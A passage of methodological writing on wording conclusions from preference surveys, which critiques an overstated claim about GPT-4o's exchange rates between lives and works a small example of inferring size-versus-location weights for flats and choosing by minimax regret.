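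A conclusion should be worded to match the question that respondents answered. "GPT-4o would trade ten American lives for one Japanese life" describes an action, but the evidence was a ratio calculated from curves fitted to one-letter answers. A more accurate sentence would give the ratio, the wording of the options, and how much the ratio changed when the wording or task changed.

For the flats, a complete report could be this short:

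The respondent chose (3, 1) over (1, 2) and (1, 3) over (2, 1), with no option to answer "equal". We assumed that utility is a weighted sum of size and location, with weights that add up to 1, and that both answers were free of error. Any weight on size between 1/3 and 2/3 fits. For all these weights, (5, 1) is better than (2, 2), but the answers don't determine the order of (3, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). If no more questions can be asked, we suggest (2, 2), because it keeps the largest possible regret lowest, at 1/3 in these units. If we fixed the weight on location at 1 instead, (3, 1) would do equally well by the same rule.
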